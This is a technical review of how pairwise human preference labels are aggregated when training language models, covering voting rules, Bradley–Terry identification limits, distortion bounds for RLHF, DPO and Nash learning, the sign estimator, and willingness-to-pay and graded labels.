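- Quantile fairness makes the lowest rank that anyone gives the policy as high as possible. Here it selects the coin toss, the only policy that everyone ranks at least as high as 1/2.
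- Under the proportional veto, a group with 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40% of the space to it. Persons 1, 2 and 3 can block X, because all three prefer half of the space to it.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always survives the proportional veto, up to a small margin of error, and that there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the space. The coin toss shows that a policy can be fair in this sense but unattractive. It gives no weight to the agreement between persons 4 and 5, and it would give every user a random answer if the three prompts were medical.

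Applying these rules requires knowing how each person trades off one prompt against another, but not how her stakes compare with anyone else's. Doubling all of one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward, but it doesn't change how she ranks the policies. Her rewards must still be on a common scale across prompts, and that scale can't be determined from error-free pairwise choices on single prompts. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the developer has already recovered each person's rewards accurately, for instance from her behaviour.

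The rules were tested on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one set-up, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were in arbitrary units. Inequality, measured by the Gini index, was 0.44 when the inspector maximised the sum of rewards and 0.02 under both the Borda count and quantile fairness. The index is 0 when everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst policies. Maximising a sum can therefore go badly wrong when people's units mean different things, but this test doesn't show that it would do badly with comparable units.

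Computing a winner is hard in the worst case for some of these rules, including approval voting with thresholds above 7/8. Every rule took less than ten minutes in the experiments, which had 243 situations and six actions. Alamdari and colleagues write that going beyond thousands of people, situations and actions will need better algorithms. A language model has vastly more possible responses, and most of the policy space would be policies that write gibberish. Any competent model would then rank near the top for everyone, so the ranks would hardly distinguish between competent models. Developers would probably have to restrict the space to policies they might use, and that choice would affect the ranks.

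### People, votes or welfare

The best case for following the majority of people is that they will live with a whole model. If an office has to adopt one assistant for everything, X will serve persons 1, 2 and 3 worse than Y would, and they can outvote their colleagues. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) points out that a negotiated outcome without majority support won't be ratified. Requiring majority support also need not greatly reduce how often people get the response they prefer. In the five-person example, X gives people the response they prefer in 9 of the 15 cases. The compromise does so in 8, and four of the five people would support it against its exact opposite. Fritsch and Wattenhofer prove that with three issues, some package with majority support always matches people's preferences in at least 5/6 as many cases as the best possible package.

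Counting votes on responses makes more sense when each user sends only one prompt. Each user then sees only one of the model's responses, and X gives 60% of users the response they prefer. Response votes are also much cheaper to collect than considered judgements of whole models, and the developer doesn't need to know who cast them. But the vote of a user who slightly prefers one joke to another counts as much as the vote of a user who would be harmed by a wrong dose.

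Adding up welfare accounts for that difference. Suppose each person gains one unit of welfare on each prompt where they get the response they prefer. If X is chosen instead of Y, persons 4 and 5 each gain three units and persons 1, 2 and 3 each lose one, so X is better by 6 − 3 = 3 units. Fritsch and Wattenhofer's measure of matching opinions gives the same result. When stakes are equal, the majority's choice on each prompt always gives the higher total welfare.

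With unequal stakes it may not. If every response matters more than twice as much to persons 1, 2 and 3 as to the other two, Y has the higher total welfare. Nash learning has a guaranteed limit on how much average welfare it can lose, but it can't detect this change, because every vote on a response or a model would be the same as before.

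## Recovering average welfare from the comparisons of people who disagree

A model's average welfare is the value each person gets from it, averaged over everyone concerned. Developers can't observe this directly, so they need to know whether enough pairwise labels from enough people would reveal which model has the highest average welfare.

Error-free labels wouldn't reveal average welfare, because they don't show how strongly anyone prefers a response. If everyone's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula with the same noise scale, repeated choices by any one person would reveal how strongly she prefers one response to another. But developers usually pool one or a few labels from each of many people, and pooling loses much of that information.

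### Two responses to one prompt

Suppose that replacing an old response with a new one raises welfare by 5 units for each of 20% of people and lowers it by half a unit for each of the others. Average welfare rises by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 units. With a noise scale of 1, the people who gain choose the new response 99.3% of the time and the others choose it 37.8% of the time, so it gets 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% = 50.1% of the labels.

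A population that didn't care either way would split 50 to 50. The mirror image of the first population would also split almost exactly 50 to 50, even though 20% lose 5 units, 80% gain half a unit, and average welfare falls by 0.6. (Changing the half unit to 0.504 makes the split even.) With one label per person, the developer can't tell whether the new response raises average welfare, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, however many people she asks.

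This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A gain of 5 is ten times as large as a loss of 0.5, but it moves a person's chance of choosing the new response only about four times as far, by 49 percentage points compared with 12. If the link between value and choice were a straight line, a person with a gap of g would choose the new response with probability ½ + c·g. The average of these probabilities is ½ plus c times the average gap, so the share of labels would reveal average welfare. Halpern and colleagues point out that only a straight line has this property. With any curved link, two populations can produce the same share of labels but have different average gaps. But a straight line can describe choices only over a limited range of gaps, because beyond it the probabilities would be below 0 or above 1.

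A reward fitted to pooled labels can favour a response that lowers average welfare by any amount. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people gain 1 unit from a response and 30% lose more than that. The 70% choose the response 73.1% of the time, so it gets 0.7 × 73.1% = 51.2% of the labels even if the 30% never choose it. The fitted reward therefore favours it whether each of the 30% loses 3 units or 3 million.

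Aouad and colleagues also work out whose preferences the fit discounts. They assume that the value of a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ from person to person, and that the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then a weighted average of everyone's preferences, in which a person counts in proportion to the average variance of her choices. The variance of a choice is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that she picks a given response, so it is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 for a choice she makes 99% of the time. Their formula implies that as a person's preferences get stronger, her weight falls in inverse proportion, so her influence on the fitted reward levels off. This is milder than their own conclusion that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most.

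### What a fitted reward ranks

With unlimited labels and a separate score for every response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, which may not track average welfare. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the data.

The proof takes three steps. At the best fit, no change to any single score can improve the fit. For the logistic loss, this means that each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate:

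average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y),

where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on tournament results.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO produces the same ranking. The higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. The paper illustrates the consequences with three equally common types of people who value summaries of different lengths.

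| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

The medium summary has the highest Borda score and the lowest average welfare. Two of the three types mildly prefer it to each alternative, and their votes slightly outweigh those of the type that strongly prefers the alternative. The margin is tiny, but without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training would put all the probability on the medium summary.

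Borda scores also depend on how often each alternative appears in the data. In another of their examples, people of type A value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and people of type B value them at 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% gives the first response the top Borda score instead of the second, although nobody's preferences changed and the second response still has the highest average value. More labels wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

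To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated the possible answers as the responses. For 306 questions, about 20%, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. They inferred how much each political group valued each answer from the share of the group that gave it, so the result depends on a model of how people answer surveys.

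Near-duplicates affect the scores for the same reason. If the data contain fifty paraphrases of one answer, every other response's score mostly reflects its chance of beating that answer. Some developers also replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. This discards the limited information that a 90 to 10 split gives about strength of preference. The Borda result fails when the reward model can't give every response its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

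### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare of the model it chooses, in the worst case over all populations. They consider one prompt at a time and assume that every person's value u for every response lies between 0 and 1. A person picks y over y′ with probability

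σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))).

The parameter η measures how strongly choices respond to value. It is the log odds that a person picks a response worth 1 to her over one worth 0. If she picks the worse response once in 100 times, η = log 99, or about 4.6.

Most of their bounds involve the quantity

d(η) = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½).

The numerator is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of 0, and the denominator is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. The ratio therefore measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. It is 2.34 when η = 4.6 and approaches η/2 as η grows. When η is close to 0, people's choices are very erratic and the ratio is close to 1, so less welfare is at risk with unlimited labels.

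No method can guarantee a distortion below d(η) when there are many possible responses and each person gives one label. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and the rest at a tiny positive amount. If η is 4.6, that amount is 0.01 and the minority is 2.3% of people, then the labels split 50-50 on every pair of responses. The special response has an average value of 0.023 and each of the others 0.0098, but the labels don't reveal which one is special, so a method can find it only by luck.

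If each person gives two or more labels, patterns in their choices might reveal the special response. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for any method that, like most reasonable voting rules, gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response.

Nash learning, which looks for a model that no feasible rival beats more than half the time, achieves d(η) exactly. The proof relies on the fact that, whatever a person's values, her chance of choosing y over y′ satisfies

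P(y ≻ y′) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u(y) − (σ(η) − ½) · u(y′).

If y is drawn from the Nash model and y′ from the feasible model with the highest average welfare, the left-hand side averages at least zero, because the Nash model wins at least half the time. Averaging the right-hand side over people then shows that η/4 times the Nash model's welfare is at least (σ(η) − ½) times the best achievable welfare. Dividing gives the bound d(η). The same argument holds when a limit on KL divergence restricts which models are feasible.

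| Method | No limit on KL | With a limit on KL |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | At least d(η) | At least d(η) |
| Nash learning | d(η) | d(η) |
| RLHF and DPO | Above d(η), at most d(η)² | Can grow exponentially with η |

At η = 4.6, d(η)² is about 5.5. For large η, the distortion of RLHF without a limit is at least about η, twice that of Nash learning.

A KL limit can make RLHF and DPO much worse because it can force them to choose between responses whose rewards are poorly estimated from the data. Take three responses, a, b and c, with η = 4.6. Suppose 96% of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. The average values are 0.96 for c, 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons are between c and one of the other two. The 4% almost always choose b over c, so b wins 4.9% of its comparisons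 with c, while a wins only 4.6%. The reward model therefore ranks b above a.

That does no harm if training can make the model give c. But if the starting model gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c, a KL limit of log 2 prevents training from switching the model to c, so the choice is between a and b. RLHF makes the model give b, which yields less than a fifth of the welfare of a. When η = 10, the same construction with a valued at 0.1 and a minority of 0.02% makes welfare under RLHF 500 times lower than it would be with a.

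The example needs a response that is very common in the comparisons and very rare in the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons and the starting model have the same distribution of responses, as they would if a developer drew both responses in every pair from the starting model. They also show that the distortion has no upper limit when the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

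A large ratio here can correspond to a small loss of welfare. In the example behind the lower bound, the loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, because every response is worth almost nothing to the average person. Suppose instead, still with η = 4.6, that 40% of people gain 1 from a new response and 60% lose 0.35. The new response is better by 0.19 on average but gets only 49.6% of the labels. If the developer rejects it, the loss is much larger than in the first example, even though the ratio is only 1.9.

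The bound for Nash learning also extends from single prompts to whole models, with prompts weighted by how often they come up, if every prompt uses the same 0-to-1 scale and the same η. This requirement makes the guarantee weak when stakes vary a lot. In the three-prompt example, the medical error matters 500 times as much as each minor fault. If people notice the better spelling 73% of the time, η must be about 500, and the guarantee allows a 250-fold loss.

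### The sign estimator

Gölz and colleagues allow any population, while Aouad and colleagues get a better result by restricting how people differ. They assume that individual values are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person whose values for a set of responses differ from the average by some amounts, another person's differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The usual statistical models in economics, in which preferences follow a normal distribution, have this property.

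With symmetry, the response with the higher average welfare always gets most of the labels. If the average gap between two responses is zero, every person who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, so the labels split evenly. Increasing the average gap raises everyone's chance of choosing the response that is better on average, so that response gets more than half the labels. The first example breaks the symmetry assumption because the 20% are 4.4 units above the average and nobody is 4.4 units below it.

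The sign estimator therefore picks the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most labels. The standard loss also depends on how confidently the reward predicts each label, which biases its results even when the population is symmetric. The number of agreements is hard to maximize exactly in training because it changes in jumps. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training goes on.

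In general the estimator recovers only the order of responses. If value is a weighted sum of features, it also recovers the average weights up to a common factor, and so the relative sizes of all the gaps in value between responses. Knowing only which response in each pair is better is enough for this, because some pairs trade one feature against another. Suppose a majority accepts a slight inaccuracy in return for a much clearer answer but rejects a larger inaccuracy. The point at which it switches shows how accuracy trades against clarity. The data must therefore include pairs that combine small differences of every kind. If medical answers differ only in accuracy, and other answers differ only in style, their labels can't show that trade-off.

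Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini simulated each one from a summary of a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions, and estimated the probability that the person would prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted feature weights to each simulated person, treated those weights as the true ones, and drew noisy labels from them.

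The reward from standard training ranked pairs of responses differently from the true average about 12% of the time, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator's reward. The simulated population wasn't symmetric, so the method can help even when its assumption fails. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

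The test makes the estimator's task easier because the researchers constructed the true values as weighted sums of features. Two simulated people also differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, although the estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, which is still large. A reward with an error of that size can order 92% of pairs correctly and still represent the relative importance of improvements quite inaccurately, and trade-offs between prompts depend on that relative importance.

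### Labels that restore identification

Developers can also collect different labels instead of assuming more about the population. They could, for example, compare responses that hardly differ, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps. With a tenth of the change in the first example, 20% of people would gain 0.5 and 80% would lose 0.05. The new response would get 51.4% of the labels, and four times the excess over 50% is 0.058, close to the true average gain of 0.06. But someone has to write a response with a tenth of the change for everyone, and distinguishing 51.4% from 50% takes several thousand labels.

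Another approach is to ask each person more than once. If everyone in the first example labels the same pair twice, the two labels match 62% of the time, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. The higher rate shows that people have strong and conflicting preferences, but not which response gives higher average welfare, because the mirror-image population also has a 62% match rate. A third label would show this, because the new response wins all three times for 24% of people in the first population and 19% in its mirror image.

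Shirali and colleagues use two labels from each person to estimate how much people's gaps vary, then correct DPO's prediction of each choice for that variance. The correction is approximate and by itself couldn't distinguish the first population from its mirror image. In a small simulation with three types of people, the corrected DPO favoured the responses with the highest average value, while ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them.

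Two comparisons of different pairs can reveal more. Halpern and colleagues describe results for models in which each person's value is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everybody is indifferent from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under further conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, and the developer can then maximise average welfare or a more egalitarian goal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that identifying types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. That may well be true in general, but the results for weighted sums show that it doesn't hold when the developer knows the features and which labels came from the same person.

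Choices among three responses reveal more than choices between two, even if each person makes only one choice. In the first example, we can add a third response that everyone values exactly as much as the old one. If people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as Bradley–Terry implies for pairs, 38.3% of them will pick the new response. In the indifferent population 33.3% will, and in the mirror image 36.2%, so the choices now distinguish the three populations. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-three choices identify almost everything about the distribution of preferences, again under structural conditions on how people's values arise.

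Shirali and colleagues also study the richest design, in which the developer knows the types of people and gets a label from every type on every pair. Their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose there are two types, with gaps g₁ and g₂ in favour of the new response. The odds that a type picks the new response are e^g, so the odds that both pick the new response rather than both picking the old one are e^(g₁) · e^(g₂) = e^(g₁+g₂). The log odds that a unanimous choice favours the new response are therefore the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

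This method recovers average welfare exactly, but it can discard most of the comparisons. If the first example has five equally common types, one that gains 5 and four that lose 0.5, all five agree only about 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the model directly on such labels and always finds the right answer has to discard every disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels but takes more computation.

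In a test of the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, three simulated types preferred long, short and medium-length responses respectively. The method raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. For every pair, the experiment drew new labels from the simulated types until all three agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels.

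| Labels | What they identify | Structural assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One per person, on responses that hardly differ | Average gaps | Everyone's gap shrinks in the same proportion |
| One per person, with the sign estimator | Order of average values, and relative gaps if value is a weighted sum of features | People's values are symmetric around the average |
| Two comparisons per person | Distribution of preferences | Value is a weighted sum of known features |
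| Best of three | Nearly all of the distribution of preferences | A model of how people's values arise |
| One from every type on every pair | Average gaps | A known list of types, with the same values within each type |

A developer can also represent the disagreement instead of estimating average welfare. Without annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same labels. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore train several reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Each reward function then yields its own model. This preserves the disagreement but doesn't capture how strongly people prefer a response.

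### Comparing value between people

All these methods, except the last, average numbers that belong to different people. What makes one person's unit equal to another's?

We can't answer this from choices because they reveal only differences in value divided by noise, which is also why we can't use them to compare prompts when one evaluator's noise varies. Suppose a response raises Ana's welfare by 10 units and lowers Ben's by 2, but Ana's noise scale is 10 and Ben's is 1. The log odds of choosing it are 1 for Ana and −2 for Ben. A method that adds these will reject the response, however many comparisons Ana and Ben make, even though the response would raise total welfare by 8.

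The methods above avoid the problem by assumption. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone has the same distribution of random errors, and Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone has the same η. In effect, both treat people who choose more consistently as having more at stake. Someone who is decisive about everything therefore gets more influence than someone who is hesitant about everything, even though the hesitant person may only be tired or unfamiliar with the subject.

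Comparing people's units is still less demanding than comparing their levels. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that among rules for combining people's rewards, only weighted sums, up to an added constant, rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Other rules fail because choices never fix a person's zero point. Suppose response y is worth 3 to one person and 1 to another, while y′ is worth 2 to each. A developer who cares most about the worst-off person will choose y′. Adding 10 to both of the second person's values changes none of her choices, but now the first person is worse off under either response, and the same developer will choose y. Multiplying the two people's values together, another egalitarian rule, also favors y′ before the change and y after it. The sums for the two responses are tied both before and after the change.

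This shows that choices alone can't support a goal that depends on levels. It isn't an argument against caring about the worst off, or for equal weights over unequal ones. Shirali and colleagues choose the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification, and they call the choice a social and policy question. Aouad and colleagues appeal to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. In its usual form, the theorem shows that if individuals and society both rank lotteries consistently, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual values. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

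A developer could choose them by normalization, for example by rescaling each person's values so that her worst response gets 0 and her best gets 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so that a patient who might get the wrong dose has no more at stake than a reader who slightly prefers one joke to another. Gölz and colleagues only require values to lie between 0 and 1, which lets some people have less at stake than others, but then comparisons between people depend on the common η. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts of money by their spread, which assumes that labellers care equally on the whole and differ only in what they care about. Without that step, a richer labeller who offers ten times as much for every improvement would count ten times as much.

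Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on exactly how different people's units of value compare. If everyone prefers the same model, it wins under any positive weights. In the first example, let a unit of value to the 20% who gain count w times as much as a unit to the 80% who lose. The new response is better if 0.2 × 5 × w > 0.8 × 0.5, or w > 0.4. A developer who knew the gains and losses in each person's own units would only have to settle whether the first group's units are worth more than 0.4 times as much as the second group's.

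## Measuring strength of preference: what annotators can report

Developers can ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another instead of inferring it from their choices. Willingness-to-pay labels identify the best model only if the amounts are right, so their usefulness depends on whether labellers can say how much better one response is, on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt.

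### The CardinalPrefs data

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements in a public dataset called CardinalPrefs. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, at an average of about $15 an hour. A labeller saw a prompt with two responses, put the better response on top and typed the most she would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. The labellers did not actually pay these amounts. The dataset also includes the labels that give values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

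The labellers said that naming an amount made each comparison roughly 6–10% slower. For a one-minute comparison, that adds about five seconds to decide what the improvement is worth. This is a small delay, but it leaves little time to weigh a medical error against a spelling mistake.

As a check, Whitfill and Slocum show one pair with a low value and one with a high value. The low value, 0.13, is for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family". The high value, 6.34, is for a full answer to a question about data structures over a response that consists only of "#NAME?". Spreadsheet programs show that message when they can't read a formula, so the labeller was probably rating the effect of a data-handling fault, not a model's mistake. The pairs show that labellers can tell a missing answer from a slightly weaker one. Putting the right values on two serious errors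 with different stakes would be harder.

On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. If this means that two labellers picked the same response, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, and 67% of the time if each independently picked the better response 79% of the time. In that case, the figure doesn't measure whether they named similar amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also paid bonuses for agreement, which gave labellers a reason to guess what the others would say.

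In the training data, each pair has a label from only one person. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation is meant to make the five labellers' amounts comparable, but it is sensitive to extreme values. If a labeller gives 5,000 amounts with a standard deviation of $1 and mistypes one as $1,000, the standard deviation rises to about $14, and her other amounts count for about a fourteenth as much.

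The normalization also assumes that everyone labels similar prompts. If a developer sent all the medical prompts to a doctor and all the limericks to a poet, the normalization would make medicine and limericks equally important. Assigning prompts at random avoids this, but it makes less use of the doctor's expertise because she has to label limericks too.

### Two arguments against Bradley–Terry

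Whitfill and Slocum use the data to argue that Bradley–Terry doesn't capture strength of preference. They take Bradley–Terry to imply that values follow a logistic distribution, but they find that the normalized amounts have a sharper peak than a logistic distribution and tails that fall off faster.

But Bradley–Terry assumes that the noise is logistic when someone chooses between a given pair of responses. It doesn't constrain how the gaps vary from pair to pair. If half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 1 and the other half a gap of 3, a plot of the gaps would show two spikes, not a logistic curve, but every choice could still follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Testing the formula requires repeated choices between the same responses.

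Whitfill and Slocum also use a training experiment to argue that the amounts are more than noise. They trained one model on the amounts and another, using DPO, on only the direction of each preference, then compared each model's reward gaps with the amounts on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. They reason that the two errors would be similar if the amounts were only noise.

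This comparison favours the first model, because it is trained to minimize the error being measured and DPO isn't. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 3. A model that scores them as 2, 4 and 6 gets their relative sizes exactly right, but its mean squared error is 4.67. A model that scores all three as 2 has learned nothing about strength, yet its error is 0.67.

Whitfill and Slocum rescale the amounts to match the spread of Bradley–Terry rewards, so a mismatch in units this large is unlikely. But training on squared error also pulls a model's predictions toward the average when the amounts are hard to predict. Suppose DPO's gaps have the same spread as the amounts and a correlation of 0.3 with them. Shrinking all the gaps by the same factor would cut the error by 35% without adding any information. If the gaps' spread were 1.5 times that of the amounts, shrinking them would cut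 the error by 61%.

A fairer test would multiply DPO's gaps by the single number that fits best before comparing the errors. Another option is a measure that ignores units, such as the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The amounts may well contain information that plain choices lack, but neither of these arguments establishes that they do.

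### Stated and actual payments

People often say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review to argue that the difference is usually not large. That review, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, combined 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because a few ratios were very large, up to a maximum of 25.

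Later reviews give different averages for how much people overstate their willingness to pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an overstatement of 21% across 77 studies of private goods. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstated by a factor of two.

If a labeller doubles every amount she reports, only the unit changes, and a developer using her reports will still rank the models in the same order. But if she exaggerates more on some prompts than on others, the developer can rank the wrong model first.

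Murphy and colleagues' main finding is that exaggeration grows with the amount stated. They give predicted ratios of about 1 at $10, 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50. Their simplest regression implies higher ratios, such as 1.84 at $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55, which also rise with the amount.

Suppose model A makes one improvement that a labeller prices at $32.50, and model B makes three others that she prices at $10 each. Her stated amounts favour A by $2.50. But she would actually pay about $16 for A's improvement and $30 for B's three according to the first set of ratios, or about $12 and $15 according to the simplest regression, so B is the better model on either estimate.

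It isn't certain that larger amounts cause more exaggeration. When stated amounts are noisy, the highest ones are more likely to be too high by chance, which could explain part of the pattern. Schmidt and Bijmolt found only weak evidence that overstatement rises with value, by about 0.02% for each extra dollar (p = 0.066).

They did find a clear difference between types of product. Direct questions led people to overstate by 9% for convenience goods, which take little searching, and by 28% for specialty goods, which take a lot. If labellers exaggerated by the same percentages on everyday and unusual requests, the unusual requests would get about 17% too much weight relative to everyday ones. An error of that size matters only when two models are close. It wouldn't change the choice in the three-prompt example, where the medical error outweighs the other two differences by 250 to 1.

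Developers can reduce the bias. Some of the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed tested corrections, such as reminding people of their budgets or adjusting for how unsure they were. Across nine studies, the median ratio was 1.18 with such corrections and 2.66 without.

Another option is to use real money. In a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a person names the most she would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her amount, she has to buy at that price. Otherwise she can't buy. Her amount affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by naming her true value. A developer could run this with users who want better answers to their own questions, but it would make less sense with hired labellers, who have no use for the answer to a stranger's question.

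### Whose value the amounts measure

A labeller who reads someone else's question about a drug could report what the correct answer is worth to her, to the user or to the developer. She might pay nothing for it, while the user might pay $100 and a developer who fears a lawsuit might pay far more. Whitfill and Slocum's theory requires the developer's value, but they ask the labeller what she herself would be happy to spend.

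In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing the wording of the question moved people's stated preferences towards whichever model of preference the researchers had chosen. The experiments used simple decision problems, not chatbot responses, but they suggest that a developer could train labellers to consider the right stakes, and that the scale depends partly on how the developer words the question.

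A labeller's income also matters if she won't name an amount she couldn't afford, because the most serious errors will then get too little weight. For a labeller paid $15 an hour, $100 is nearly seven hours' pay.

Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that a person's budget limits what she actually pays but not what she says she would pay. Real payments could therefore be a worse guide than stated ones to how a developer values the most serious errors.

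### Scores and comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum report that earlier researchers avoided asking for strength of preference because they feared noise, inconsistent scales and extra mental effort. Some evidence supported these fears. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 participants, each of whom either gave every item a number or picked the larger of two items.

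On all seven tasks, direct comparisons took less time than numerical answers and had lower error rates than comparisons derived from those answers. When workers judged distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from their estimates. The median worker took 84 seconds to do the comparisons and 305 to give the estimates. The difference in error rates was smallest for rating advertising taglines, where no right answer exists and workers disagreed with each other on 29% of direct comparisons and 31% of those derived from scores.

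This is good evidence that comparing is better than scoring for finding which of two things is larger. It's weaker evidence about finding how much larger it is, because turning the numbers into rankings discards their sizes. Shah and colleagues also show that comparisons give better estimates of the underlying quantities when the noise in the comparisons is low enough. They suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers. Willingness-to-pay labels combine the two methods, because the labeller first compares the responses and then prices the difference. That may be why adding an amount takes so little extra time, while scoring in the 2014 tasks took up to 3.6 times as long as comparing.

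Ratings of single responses remain common in language model datasets. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes ratings as noisy because annotators use the scale inconsistently and tend towards the middle. Its analysis of HelpSteer3 found that binary choices contained most of the information needed to recover the overall preference between two responses, and scores added only a little. This finding is useful to a developer who wants to predict which response people prefer, but it doesn't show whether scores help with trade-offs between prompts.

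Ratings usually don't provide a common scale across prompts, because raters judge each response by the standards of its own prompt. If a worthless limerick and a response recommending a dangerous dose both get 1 out of 5, and a flawless limerick and a response recommending the correct dose both get 5, fixing either response adds four points. Adding up the ratings therefore treats the two fixes as equally important.

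### "Much better", three days later

In graded comparisons, annotators report whether one response is slightly or much better than the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair came from a model with access to personal information about the participant, and the other came from the same model without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

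| First judgement | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The pattern fits "much better" expressing a stronger preference, but the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The rates count only a repeated preference for the same response, so they slightly understate consistency if some participants moved to "about the same". But these participants were judging answers to their own questions, and hired labellers may be less consistent when judging answers to other people's questions.

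The retest shows whether people preferred the same response, not whether they reported the same strength of preference. Someone who first called a response "much better" and later called it "slightly better" would count as consistent. The equivalent test for willingness to pay would be whether a labeller who names $5 today names a similar amount next week, and agreement on which response is better doesn't show that.

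The label "much better" doesn't put different prompts on a common scale either. An annotator can say that one limerick is much better than another, and also that a safe dose is much better than a lethal one. Khorasani and colleagues gave the label the same margin on every prompt, but they assumed the margins were equal; the annotators didn't report it. The top category also has no upper limit, so the most important differences all get the same label.

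### Asking about trade-offs directly

A labeller can also compare improvements on different prompts without using money, for example by choosing between fixing a spelling mistake for certain and having a chance of fixing a medical error. If she values the spelling fix at 0.2 and the medical fix at 100, she should be indifferent when that chance is 1 in 500.

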